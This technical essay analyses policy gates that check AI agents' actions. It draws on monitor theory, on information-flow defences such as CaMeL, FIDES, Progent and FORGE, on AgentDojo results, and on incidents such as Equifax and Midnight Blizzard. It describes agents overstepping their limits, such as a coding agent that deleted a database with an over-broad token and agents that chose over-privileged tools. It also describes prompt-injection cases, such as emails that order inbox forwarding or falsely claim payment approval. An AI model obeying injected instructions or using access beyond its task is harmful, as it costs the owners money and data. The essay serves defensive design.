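If the agent's machine can reach only the gate, a forgotten tool or a stray password is much less dangerous. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its hacking exercises. It will also require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It could, for example, copy the tools agents need to an internal server and block everything else.

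Network rules work poorly when useful and harmful actions go to the same address. An agent that manages web domains on Railway has to reach Railway's API, which also accepts requests to delete volumes. A rule that allows the connection cannot separate the two kinds of request, especially if the traffic is encrypted. Default deny blocks destinations the agent never needs, but for the rest the owner still needs narrow credentials and checks at the resource.

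### An inventory of effects

None of these measures helps with a route nobody knows about. The OCC ordered Capital One to list the controls in its cloud systems, test them against the list, and either fix each gap or formally accept the risk. It also told the bank's auditors to check that management's inventory of equipment and software was complete.

For an agent, the list should start from effects, because a list of gates cannot show what they miss. The shop might ask every way in which its agent could give away money or goods:

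| Route | Behind the refund gate? |
|---|---|
| Refund tool | Yes |
| Store-credit tool | No |
| Discount codes | No |
| Free replacement orders | No |
| A payment-database password in a settings file | No |

The last row is the easiest to miss, because the password does not appear in the agent's list of tools. The PocketOS token was this kind of credential. An owner should therefore search the agent's machine for credentials as well as reading its configuration. The search would not have revealed the flaw in Entra ID, since the tokens were undocumented and the faulty interface belonged to Microsoft. An inventory can cover only what the owner knows to exist, or what a vendor knows and is willing to publish.

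The shop could make a missed route less harmful by giving the gate the only copy of every payment credential, so that an ungated tool would have nothing to pay with. Abdelwahab recommends something similar, a connection to Railway with predefined tools and no tokens on disk, but goes too far in concluding that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. If someone leaves an old token on the same machine, the agent can use it and ignore the new connection.

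Moving the credentials also makes the gate a deputy with a lot of authority, as Capital One's firewall was. The refund gate's credential should therefore only allow it to pay refunds and read the few records its rules need, so that someone who tricks the gate doesn't also get the customer database.

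## Policies that cannot be enforced one action at a time

Some harm comes only from several actions together, and a gate can let it through even if it receives every action and applies its rules correctly to each one. Suppose a customer of the shop emails complaints about ten old orders. The agent requests a refund of $199 on each, always to the card used for the order. The refund gate's first rule sets a limit of $200 per order, so all ten requests pass and the shop pays out $1,990. The customer may be honest, perhaps having received a faulty batch, but the owner set the limit so that a manager would review large refunds, and no manager reviewed the ten refunds together.

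To catch this, the gate has to count across orders. The shop could add a condition to the first rule:

new refund + the customer's unapproved refunds in the last 30 days ≤ $500

The first two refunds come to $398 and pass. The gate blocks the third because it would bring the total to $597. The second rule needs a matching change so that a manager can approve refunds above either limit.

A gate with this rule must store the amount and date of each customer's recent refunds, because old ones drop out of the total one by one. A limit per calendar month would need only one number per customer, but then someone could collect $500 on the 31st and another $500 the next day. The record also has to outlast the conversation. AWS's gate can keep a running total within a session, but ten emails may start ten sessions, each with a total of zero. If the gate counts by customer, a person with ten accounts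 gets ten limits. A daily limit for the whole shop would prevent this, but it would also block honest refunds after a product recall.

### What a gate with memory can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program before a step that would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors are of this type. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done on other inputs. This puts three requirements on the policy:

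1. It must judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can make it acceptable. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a bad beginning in the hope of a good end.
3. A run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there is no moment at which to halt it.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, which means that some identifiable bad thing never happens. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs, σ is a run and σ[..i] is its first i steps, the definition is:

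if σ ∉ Γ, there is an i such that σ[..i] followed by τ is ∉ Γ, for every continuation τ

The $500 limit is a safety property because once the third refund breaks it, nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the violation. Basin (2012) also classifies access rules that depend on history as safety properties.

Schneider models the monitor as an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the program's steps and halts the program when its current state has no transition for the next step. One example policy forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, and the first file read moves it to a "file read" state, which has no transition for sending. It needs only one bit of memory to enforce this policy. For the $500 limit, its state would be the table of recent refunds.

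A promise that every customer who returns an item will eventually get a refund is not a safety property, because the refund could always still come, so the run never goes wrong beyond repair. A gate can halt the agent before it pays the wrong person, but halting it can't make it issue a refund. Adding a five-day deadline makes the promise a safety property, because the fifth day ending without a refund is a definite bad event. Schneider shows that a monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the program doesn't stop time from passing.

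The monitors in the theorem have memory, so gates are not limited to judging each action on its own. That memory is finite on a real computer, but Schneider argues that the policies people care about need only modest amounts. An owner can also replace an unenforceable policy with a stricter one that can be enforced, and accept some false refusals. The shop doesn't need a gate for the eventual refund, because a nightly program that lists returns without refunds would be enough.

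### Gates that hold actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as halt the program. Such a monitor can hold back actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then perform them once they form an acceptable sequence. Databases use the same idea for transactions.

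Suppose the shop wants every exchange to be all or nothing, so that the agent never cancels an order without creating its replacement. A monitor that only halts can't enforce this exactly. The cancellation is unacceptable alone but becomes acceptable once the replacement follows, so the policy breaks the second of Schneider's requirements. A monitor that edits can hold the cancellation until the agent tries to create the replacement, then carry out both. If the agent never tries, the old order stands.

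Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method can enforce what they call renewal properties. For a policy P and an endless run σ, the definition is:

σ satisfies P if and only if infinitely many beginnings of σ satisfy P

Under a renewal property, an acceptable endless run keeps returning to a point where everything so far is acceptable, and at each such point the monitor can release what it holds. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some other policies. The definition restricts only endless runs. If every run ends, as a support conversation does, an editing monitor can enforce any policy on single runs, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and that a computer can decide whether a finished run is acceptable.

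This result covers less than it seems to, because the proof assumes that the monitor can pretend an action has happened until it decides whether to allow it. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A monitor can't pretend to send a message and wait to see what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the message is sent. Agents often face this problem, since they call many tools to learn from the result. The refund gate could hold the day's refunds until midnight and release them only if the totals look normal, because the agent can go on working before the money moves. But it could not hold back a question to the courier about a lost parcel in the same way, because the agent needs the answer.

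### Leaks that no single run reveals

A ban on leaking information is harder to enforce, because whether the agent has leaked something depends on more than one run. Suppose the shop secretly marks some customers for fraud checks, and the agent must not reveal who they are. A marked customer asks when a refund will arrive, and the agent answers "five days". That answer reveals nothing if the agent tells every customer "five days", but it reveals the mark if the agent tells unmarked customers "two days". The log of this conversation is the same in both cases.

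Clarkson and Schneider gave the general theory in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A property is a set of acceptable runs. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so it can require runs to agree with one another. A simple version of the ban on leaks requires any two runs that differ only in the secret to look the same to an outsider, so showing a violation takes two runs.

Blocking an action can create a leak. Suppose the agent answers "two days" or "five days" at random, regardless of who asks, and a gate blocks "two days" for marked customers. Any customer who hears "two days" now knows that they are not marked. Schneider made the underlying point in the 2000 paper that a set of runs can be free of leaks while a subset of it is not.

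This rules out a gate that blocks exactly the leaking runs, but a gate can still prevent leaks by blocking more than those. The rule against sending messages after reading a file keeps the file's contents out of every message, and a gate needs only one bit of memory to enforce it. The rule also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. For a small conventional program, a checker can compare pairs of runs before anyone uses the program. Nobody can do that for all the conversations a language model might have, so gates for agents rely on rules that block too much.

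### Permissions that change over time

An older result concerns systems in which users can pass permissions on. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and rights in the cells. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, rows or columns. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

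They proved that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether the right can leak. The proof uses a table to imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Rights in the cells represent the symbols on the machine's tape, commands represent its moves, and new rows and columns lengthen the tape. The right leaks exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine will halt.

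A gate can decide a request without answering that question, because it only has to check whether the right is in the table now. Schneider's paper includes an automaton that enforces rules for granting and revoking rights in this way. No algorithm can in general predict every possible future of a table that can grow without limit. If commands cannot create rows or columns, there are finitely many possible tables and a program can in principle search them all, though the search may take too long. A shop with thirty staff and a fixed list of tools can also make the question easy to answer, for instance by letting only the owner grant rights.

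### Rules that depend on where data came from

For AI agents, the main response to these problems is to track where each value came from and write rules that refer to its origin. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. Data made from several sources takes the most restrictive label of each kind, so a summary of a trusted order record and an untrusted email is untrusted.

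FORGE, the gate by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps a graph of events in which each event points to the later ones it may have influenced. One of its rules reads:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The gate denies an action if it sends something outside, depends on untrusted input, and depends on sensitive data. An event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the label passes down a chain of any length. If the agent sends two emails outside with identical text, the rule blocks the one written after reading a stranger's document and a confidential file, but not the one written after reading only public documents.

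Labels spread too far when they pass through a language model. Anything in the model's context might affect its next output, so once an agent has read one untrusted email, a cautious system has to label everything the agent writes afterward "untrusted". If the policy allows refunds only in a trusted context, a support agent could not pay any refunds after opening its first customer email.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

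CaMeL avoids this by using two language models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. A planning model writes a Python program that contains the tool calls and their order. A quarantined model processes untrusted data and cannot influence that order. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Alice's latest email, the program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and passes it to the email tool. An injection in Alice's email cannot add a step to the program.

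A malicious email can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's defence, a custom interpreter that runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. The policy can then block the agent from sending a confidential report to an address taken from an untrusted email.

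FIDES, a system from Microsoft, does not write the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let the planning model choose one call at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Suppose a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague:

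1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted emails in a variable.
2. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable. The summary goes into a second variable.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name, taken from the user's request, and the second variable as the text.
4. FIDES puts the summary in place of the variable's name, checks the labels against the policy and sends the message.

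The policy can require that the choice of tool and recipient come from a trusted source, while allowing untrusted text in the message. It can also restrict recipients to people who may read every document the message draws on. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may receive text based on both.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted data, such as whether any email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no before the planner sees it. An attacker may still cause a false "yes" and an unwanted meeting, but can't pass the planner a new instruction through a one-bit answer.

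Costa and colleagues state that FIDES blocks only direct flows of secret data. If the agent messages the warehouse only when a customer has a fraud mark, someone who sees the messages can infer the mark, even though no message contains it. To prevent this, FIDES would in effect have to ban every publicly visible action after any read of secret data. The theory allows this stricter policy, but they judged it too restrictive to be useful.

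### Permissions written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which tool calls the agent can make for the task at hand, without labelling the data. A language model writes rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, and Progent denies any call that no rule covers.

In their running example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. But the list requires a summary of recent emails, posted to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes a wider policy that includes the tools for this. It later narrows the policy so that Slack messages can go only to the user. One of the recent emails contains an injection with an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule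 allows that, but the injection might cause the model to propose one that does.

For this reason, ordinary code decides what happens to each proposal. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks for all possible arguments whether a policy allows any new call. A policy that does needs approval from a person or a preset rule. Between approvals the agent's permissions can only shrink, so the question Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked has a simple answer: the agent can't gain a right without approval.

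Security then depends on the first policy and the approver. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that updates based on malicious tool results may loosen the rules. Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every expansion in their main tests, to imitate a careless user. This is a fair worst case, but it means the solver's check blocked nothing in those tests.

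### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software while an attacker plants injections in the data it reads. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. Researchers report how often the attacker succeeds and how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an unprotected GPT-4o agent. FIDES with its policy checks switched off allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and obeying what it found there. With the checks on, none succeeded. The benchmark had recorded three, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them. The checks and variables together cost a lot of ordinary work:

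| Tasks completed with no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policy checks, no variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy already allowed many tools in untrusted contexts and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the travel figure to 68%. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably lose less. But some of the refusals were deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent.

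CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. It also reduced task success, and Yu and colleagues cite losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE matched the security of information-flow control on AgentDojo and completed substantially more tasks.

Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, even when every policy expansion was approved. The initial policy without updates reduced it to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read any untrusted text. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed this review.

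Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models and settings differ. Yu and colleagues therefore ran Progent and their own gate, compiled by NOMOS, on the same banking tasks. The agent was gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model that also wrote Progent's policies. They tested each of 16 tasks against each of 9 attacker goals twice, for 288 pairs.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
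|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

In 122 of the gated pairs, the agent followed the injection and attempted a call with the attacker's account number or password, and the gate blocked every one. The gate also let no such calls through when the injections falsely claimed that the account holder had approved the payment.

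All 16 of Progent's failures occurred because a policy written from the user's request couldn't specify the recipient, so the attacker's account number passed. Twelve came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account, and four came from refunds to someone in the transaction history. The NOMOS gate took its rule from a written bank policy, which allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. In one of the bill tasks, that rule also blocked the legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

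The comparison favours the NOMOS gate in some ways. The gate's builders ran the comparison and wrote the bank policy themselves, because AgentDojo doesn't supply one. They also revised that policy after an early version blocked ordinary tasks, so the 70.8% does not come from a fresh test. They could test only Progent's automatic version, because its public code includes no handwritten policies. With only 16 tasks, the difference between 62.5% and 70.8% may be chance. The difference in attack success is more convincing because they traced each of Progent's failures to its cause.

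### Harm that the rules permit

A score of zero means no attacker reached the goal the benchmark checks for. In 8 of the 288 gated pairs, the agent still made a payment the user had not requested. The injection told it to send the attacker a transaction containing the account number of a friend who had recently shared a pizza dinner with the user. The agent instead sent money to the friend, or in one case to another person the user had paid before. Every recipient was in the transaction history, so the rule allowed the payments.

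The payments totaled $710 with gemma. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, 11 of 140 pairs included such payments, and the total was $41,250. Most of that came from four payments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. A running total would have limited the loss, but none of the three banking rules keeps one. Preventing the loss entirely would take a rule that ties each payment to a request for it, and Yu and colleagues have not tested such a rule.

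An attacker can also manipulate the transaction history. Someone who sends the user a small payment may appear there as a known contact, and the gate would then allow payments to them. AgentDojo's attackers can change only text in existing records, so the benchmark doesn't test this.

Gates on tool calls do not stop an agent from writing harmful text. One of AgentDojo's travel injections asks the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and it succeeded four times against the NOMOS gate because there was no call to check. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, along with attacks that make the agent prefer the attacker's product among options the user would accept. FIDES can prevent an injected email from choosing a message's recipient, but the email can still make the isolated model write an empty or false summary. Requiring the message text to be trusted as well would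 prevent that, but it would also stop the agent from sending any summary of untrusted emails.

AgentDojo can also err by counting blocked attacks as successful. With Llama as the agent, it recorded 11 successful attacks on Slack even though the gate had blocked every malicious call. For that attack goal, the benchmark counts the calls the agent attempts, whether or not they run.

### The cost to ordinary tasks

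Yu and colleagues ran gemma on all four of AgentDojo's suites, each with its own written policy and three or four compiled rules.

| | Attacks, no gate | Attacks, gate | Ordinary tasks, no gate | Ordinary tasks, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

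The losses in travel and banking are small enough to be chance. On Slack, the gate left the agent unable to complete most ordinary tasks, and most of the loss came from repairing a single rule. The compiler had attached a ban on unknown recipients to several tools that have no field called "recipient", so the ban never took effect on those tools, and attacks got through in 15 of 105 pairs. With this faulty rule, the agent completed 57.1% of ordinary tasks. NOMOS detected the mismatch and substituted a broader condition, which refuses any channel or person the user did not name. After the repair, no malicious call ran in a successful attack, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks.

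The broader rule works as written. A typical Slack request is to summarise the article Bob posted and send it to the team. The user doesn't give the article's address, so the agent has to find it in a message. An injected instruction to open a web page also supplies an address in a message, so a rule that checks only whether the user named the target must treat the two requests alike.

The gate could use more information, for example by accepting any channel that already exists in the company's workspace. Yu and colleagues have not tested whether this would let attacks succeed again. The gate could also ask the user to confirm each target the agent finds, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such prompts and that attackers can persuade them to agree.

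The rule would block more legitimate work if the agent's job often involves acting on something it has read. The refund gate should block few legitimate refunds, because the right card number is in the shop's own payment records and the agent never needs to take one from an email. If the shop also had an agent that paid suppliers from emailed invoices, the same kind of rule would block the first payment to every new supplier until someone added the supplier's account to a trusted list.

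## Rules that no longer fit the system they protect

The refund gate's first rule allows refunds of up to $200 per order to the card that paid. When the owner wrote it, every order had one payment from one card. Suppose the shop then introduces gift cards and lets customers split a payment between a gift card and a bank card. Someone with a stolen gift card buys a $150 blender, puts $140 on the gift card and $10 on a bank card, and returns the blender. The agent requests a $150 refund to the bank card. That card paid part of the order and the amount is under $200, so the gate allows the refund, and the thief turns $140 of stolen credit into cash.

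This rule was correct until the shop changed, unlike firewall rules that administrators got wrong from the start. Such changes are routine. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists common reasons for updating a policy: people join, leave or change jobs, data becomes sensitive, a system gains features, and organisations move data.

A policy can also drift because exceptions accumulate. Suppose a courier strike delays hundreds of orders, and the shop adds a temporary rule that lets the agent refund up to $500 without a manager's review. The strike ends after two weeks, but nobody deletes the rule, and the owner still believes a manager reviews every refund over $200.

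A gate can also fail when something it depends on expires. Suppose the shop has added the rule that allows refunds to replacement cards, and it downloads the list of those cards from the payment company each night. When the password for the download expires, the gate keeps using its last copy of the list. It then refuses refunds to replacement cards issued since then. It also still allows refunds to any card that the payment company has since removed after matching it to the wrong customer.

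### How quickly assumptions fail

Rules rest on assumptions that nobody writes down, such as "each order has one payment" and "amounts are in dollars". A simple model shows how quickly a few small risks add up. Suppose a policy rests on 40 assumptions, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming false in any month, and nobody repairs the rules. Over a year there are 40 × 12 = 480 chances for something to go wrong, so the chance that every assumption still holds is:

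0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.008, or about 0.8%

On average, between four and five of the 40 would be false by then.

These numbers are invented, and the weakest part of the model is that it treats failures as independent. One event, such as a move to a new payment company, can break ten assumptions at once. In the extreme case where all 40 can only fail together, the chance that they all still hold after a year is 0.99¹², or about 89%. The chance for a real policy lies somewhere between the two figures.

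Giving every assumption the same risk is also unrealistic. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked a public registry of tool servers for AI agents over 89 days. On a typical day, about 1.5% of the entries changed. Compounding that rate, as the model does, predicts that 35.8% of entries will have changed after 30 days, but Bharti measured only 11.9% because the same entries kept changing. The most active 5% of entries produced 61% of the changes, while about three-quarters of the entries observed long enough never changed.

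Uneven risks do not improve the odds that a whole policy still holds, though. If 38 of the 40 assumptions could never fail and the other two each had a 20% chance of failing per month, the average number of failures per month would start out the same as with even risks, but the chance that every assumption held for the year would be 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%. However, at most two assumptions would be false, so an owner who knew which two could fail would have very little to check.

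### Equifax's expired certificate

Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, lost personal data on about 148 million people in 2017. It had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack, but to read encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, a file that proves a machine's identity. When the certificate expired, the device began passing encrypted traffic without inspecting it. Equifax failed to renew the certificate for 19 months, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

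GAO's *Data Protection*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, dates the expiry to about 10 months before the breach, which would mean the outage lasted roughly a year. By either account, the device had stopped working long before the attackers began taking data on May 13. They ran about 9,000 database queries over 76 days and extracted the results in small amounts over encrypted connections.

On July 29, an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate. Once inspection resumed, the administrator noticed signs of an intrusion, such as system commands running in unusual ways. Equifax blocked several of the addresses involved and took the affected website offline the next day.

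The device inspected traffic but did not authorise it, so its failure did not let the attackers in. They entered through a known flaw in Apache Struts, the software behind a website where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. In March, Equifax had received a government warning about the flaw and circulated it to its administrators, but the mailing list was also out of date, and the people responsible for installing the fix never got the message. A scan a week later missed the flaw.

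The intrusion became visible as soon as inspection resumed, so a working device might well have ended the theft weeks earlier. The House Oversight Committee counted more than 300 expired certificates at Equifax, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains, so the problem went well beyond one forgotten renewal. Visitors see a warning and complain when a public website's certificate expires, but an inspection device that has stopped inspecting raises no alarms, just as it would if there were no attackers on the network.

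### Access that outlives its purpose

In January 2024, Microsoft discovered that hackers had been reading its corporate email. The US and UK governments attribute the group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how it got in:

1. The hackers tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts. One worked, on an old account in a test tenant that did not require a second proof of identity.
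2. From there they took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems.
3. They created more applications, and a new user account to approve them.
4. They used the old test application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.

After the first step, the hackers used access that the test application actually had, so a gate that applied the rules perfectly would have let them through. Microsoft did not explain in its guidance why a test application had so much access to corporate systems.

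Microsoft wrote that if the same team set up the test tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure that it required a second proof of identity. A requirement that applies only to new systems leaves older, weaker ones unchanged. Microsoft advises its customers to review what each user and application is allowed to do, especially those no longer in use, and to remove unneeded permissions.

Most organisations would find many permissions to remove. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more access than they needed. A vendor that sells permission reviews has a reason to publish a low figure, and an unused permission may still be necessary, but the excess is clearly large.

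Unneeded access is a bigger risk with AI agents, because an agent may use it even when no attacker is involved. In another study cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, researchers gave 11 agents a choice of tools in 544 scenarios. Six chose a tool with more privilege than the task required in over 30% of cases. PocketOS lost its database in a similar way, when a coding agent used a token that could do far more than manage web domains.

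Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor, told Zorz (2026) that organisations plan to lock an AI agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Zorz's article, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes, and only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI.

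### Tools that change after approval

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The tools come from MCP servers, programs that anyone can publish in the public registry. A server's provider can change a tool after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider later makes it search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds, without changing the tool's name or version number. Agent software typically does not compare a tool's full definition with the one the user approved, so it does not ask for approval again. According to *MCP-38* (2026), the software also does not tell users when a definition changes, and a provider can make a tool malicious through many small changes that each look harmless.

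A well-intentioned change to a tool can make a rule ineffective. Suppose the payment company adds an optional field to its refund tool, "payout account", which overrides the card number. The refund gate's rules still check only the card and the amount. An agent misled by a malicious email could enter the right card and the attacker's account, and the gate would allow the call. The shop can prevent this by making the gate refuse any call that contains a field its rules don't cover.

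Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how common such changes are in the official registry. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version, and 51.1% of those, or about 21% of the whole registry, had changed what they advertised. Of the same 8,900, 40.6% had made a change while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different internet host under the same name.

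Many of these changes were probably harmless, since a rewritten description counts the same as a new destination. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding, but this is weak evidence of bad intent. When Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real problems. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so a new parameter like "payout account" wouldn't appear in its data.

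*ProbeID* (2026) tests tools by sending them the same calls at intervals and comparing the answers. From the 22nd day on, seven tools on 16 servers gave answers that differed from the originals, although every recorded version number was unchanged. A gate that approved tools by version number would have missed all seven changes. However, a tool's answers can change even if the tool has not. One of the seven reported current conditions, which would be expected to change. The researchers excluded another tool, which lists the folders it may access, because its answers had changed after a change on their own machine.

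*ProbeID* can refuse a tool whose answers to test calls have changed too much. Each tool's tolerance is based on its first two rounds of test calls. *ProbeID* refused three of the seven changed tools and accepted the other four. Three of those four had only one recorded test call each, which made the tolerance so wide that no answer could have exceeded it. In a separate test with tools that turned malicious after approval, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. A provider could still defeat this kind of check by giving the usual answers to familiar test calls and misbehaving on other calls.

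An easier precaution is to store a hash, a short fingerprint, of the definition the owner approved and block the tool if the hash changes. This catches a new field or a rewritten description, but not a change in the code behind them. It catches changes better than reviewing the tools with the worst record. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most would find only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few of those servers had changed their descriptions before. Roughly half of all description changes were on servers too new to have a history. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry.

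### Finding changes in access logs

Xiang and colleagues built P-DIFF, a tool that works out the policy in force from the access log. It needs only a record of who requested what, which action they attempted, and whether the system allowed it. P-DIFF therefore does not have to combine the settings of several programs, each with its own format.

P-DIFF sorts requests into groups that seem to follow one rule and keeps each group's decisions in order of time. To choose the groups, it counts how often the decision changes. With 1 for an allowed request and 0 for a denied one, the count for a group is:

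changes = |y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋₁|

P-DIFF splits a group in two if this lowers the total. For example, suppose a log contains four requests for two files, A and B:

| Requests in order | One rule for both files | A rule for each file |
|---|---|---|
| A denied, B denied, A allowed, B allowed | 1 change | 2 changes |
| A denied, B allowed, A denied, B allowed | 3 changes | 0 changes |

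P-DIFF infers one rule that somebody changed halfway through the first log, and two rules that never changed in the second. An ordinary decision tree, the method P-DIFF adapts, ignores the order of the entries and would infer from the first log a rule that allows half of all requests.

When the decision on a new request differs from the one P-DIFF predicts, P-DIFF prompts an administrator to confirm whether the change was intended. By default, it does this only when the system allows something it used to deny. After a break-in, an administrator can also use the stored history to find the change that made it possible.

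Xiang and colleagues tested P-DIFF on logs from Wikipedia, a company's firewall and three university websites. It detected 93 of 99 policy changes, with 12 false alarms, and identified the responsible change for 283 of 303 suspicious accesses. On Wikipedia, it found all 25 changes among 111 million requests over about four days without a false alarm, so reviewers would have few alerts to check.

The Wikipedia changes were real, but the other four organisations had kept no history of their policy changes, so the researchers generated random changes and rewrote the logged decisions to match. P-DIFF did worst on the company's firewall, where it found 18 of 21 changes and raised four false alarms. Results on real changes could be better or worse, because administrators do not change rules at random.

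P-DIFF mainly missed changes involving things that people rarely access. In those cases it has little evidence of the old rule, and it can't detect a new one until someone makes a request that the new rule treats differently. If nobody asked for a refund of between $200 and $500 after the shop added its strike rule, the log would contain no trace of that rule, and the first request to reveal it might come from an attacker. P-DIFF would also miss the gift-card problem, because the gate's decisions there never changed.

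### Expiry dates and unused access

An expiry date would have removed the strike rule without anyone having to remember it. Expiry dates are safest on permissions, because a default-deny gate blocks the action again when the permission lapses. When a prohibition lapses, the action it blocked may become possible.

Expiry dates can fail because an administrator who receives fifty renewal notices a month may approve them all without reading them. They also limit only how long a rule lasts, so they don't help with a permanent rule whose meaning has changed, such as the one about the card that paid.

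A report of unused access compares the permissions an owner has granted with those that people and programs have used. It could have flagged the test application that Midnight Blizzard exploited if nobody had been using it. But the report also flags permissions that are rarely used and still needed. If the shop's accountant needs a permission on one day a year, it will look unused in about three out of four 90-day reports. Permissions for restoring backups or recalling a dangerous product may go unused for years, and an owner who removes them will discover the mistake during an emergency.

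A longer reporting period reduces this problem but leaves unnecessary access in place for longer. For powerful permissions that are rarely used, it seems better to replace standing access with access on request. The accountant would then ask a manager for access once a year, and a stolen password alone would not be enough to use the permission the rest of the year.

These reports also miss access that people use but should not have. An employee who has moved to another department may keep opening the old department's files, and the report will list that permission as active.

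### Replaying recent traffic

An owner can also run recent requests through the rules again, as Yu and colleagues did with recorded conversations before deploying a gate. A deterministic gate makes the same decisions on the same requests, so the owner learns something new only by changing something or by comparing the decisions with another source.

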